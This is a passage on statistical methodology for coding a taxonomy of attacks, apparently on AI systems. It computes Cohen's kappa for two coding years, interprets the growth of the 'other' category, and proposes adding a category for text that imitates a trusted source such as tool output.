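| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders' agreement exceeds chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Because each label's share was the same for both coders, *p*ₑ is the sum of the squared shares. For 2023, that is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, so *κ* = (0.88 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.81. For 2026, *κ* = (0.70 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.59.

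The share of attacks coded "other" rose by 15 percentage points. With 200 attacks in each sample, the 95 percent interval for the rise runs from about 9 to 21 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 40 attacks in each sample, the interval would run from about 1 to 29 points, too wide to show how serious the problem is.

The new coders might also read the rules differently. To check, they relabel the 2023 sample and put 7 percent of it in "other", compared with the original 5 percent. About two points of the increase therefore seem to come from the change of coders and about 13 from changes in the attacks.

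Most disagreements between the two 2026 coders were about whether an attack belonged in "other" or in an existing category. Each coder used "other" for 40 attacks, but both used it for only 18 of the same attacks. In 44 of their 60 disagreements, one coder chose "other" and the second chose a named category.

Suppose 30 of the 62 attacks that at least one coder called "other" contain text imitating a tool's output, and these 30 come from five independent sources. Some coders chose "override" because the text gives an order, while others chose "other" because no category covered the imitation. The researchers should then revise the codebook, probably by adding a category for text that imitates a trusted source. If the 62 attacks had nothing in common, a new category wouldn't help, and the researchers would need clearer rules or fuller records.

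Other patterns call for different changes. If "other" had grown while kappa stayed near 0.81, the coders would be agreeing that the attacks were unfamiliar, and the existing definitions could probably stay. If kappa had fallen while "other" stayed at 5 percent, the likely problem would be the boundaries between the named categories, and the researchers could rewrite the definitions or let an attack have several labels. They should choose the thresholds for a revision before they see the results, since any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

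After revising the codebook, the coders relabel both samples. In the 2026 sample, fewer attacks should be labeled "Other" and kappa should rise. The 2023 labels should change only where an old attack fits the new category. The researchers should then test the new version on attacks they haven't used before, with coders who didn't help write it, because definitions written to fit the 62 attacks will work well on those attacks.
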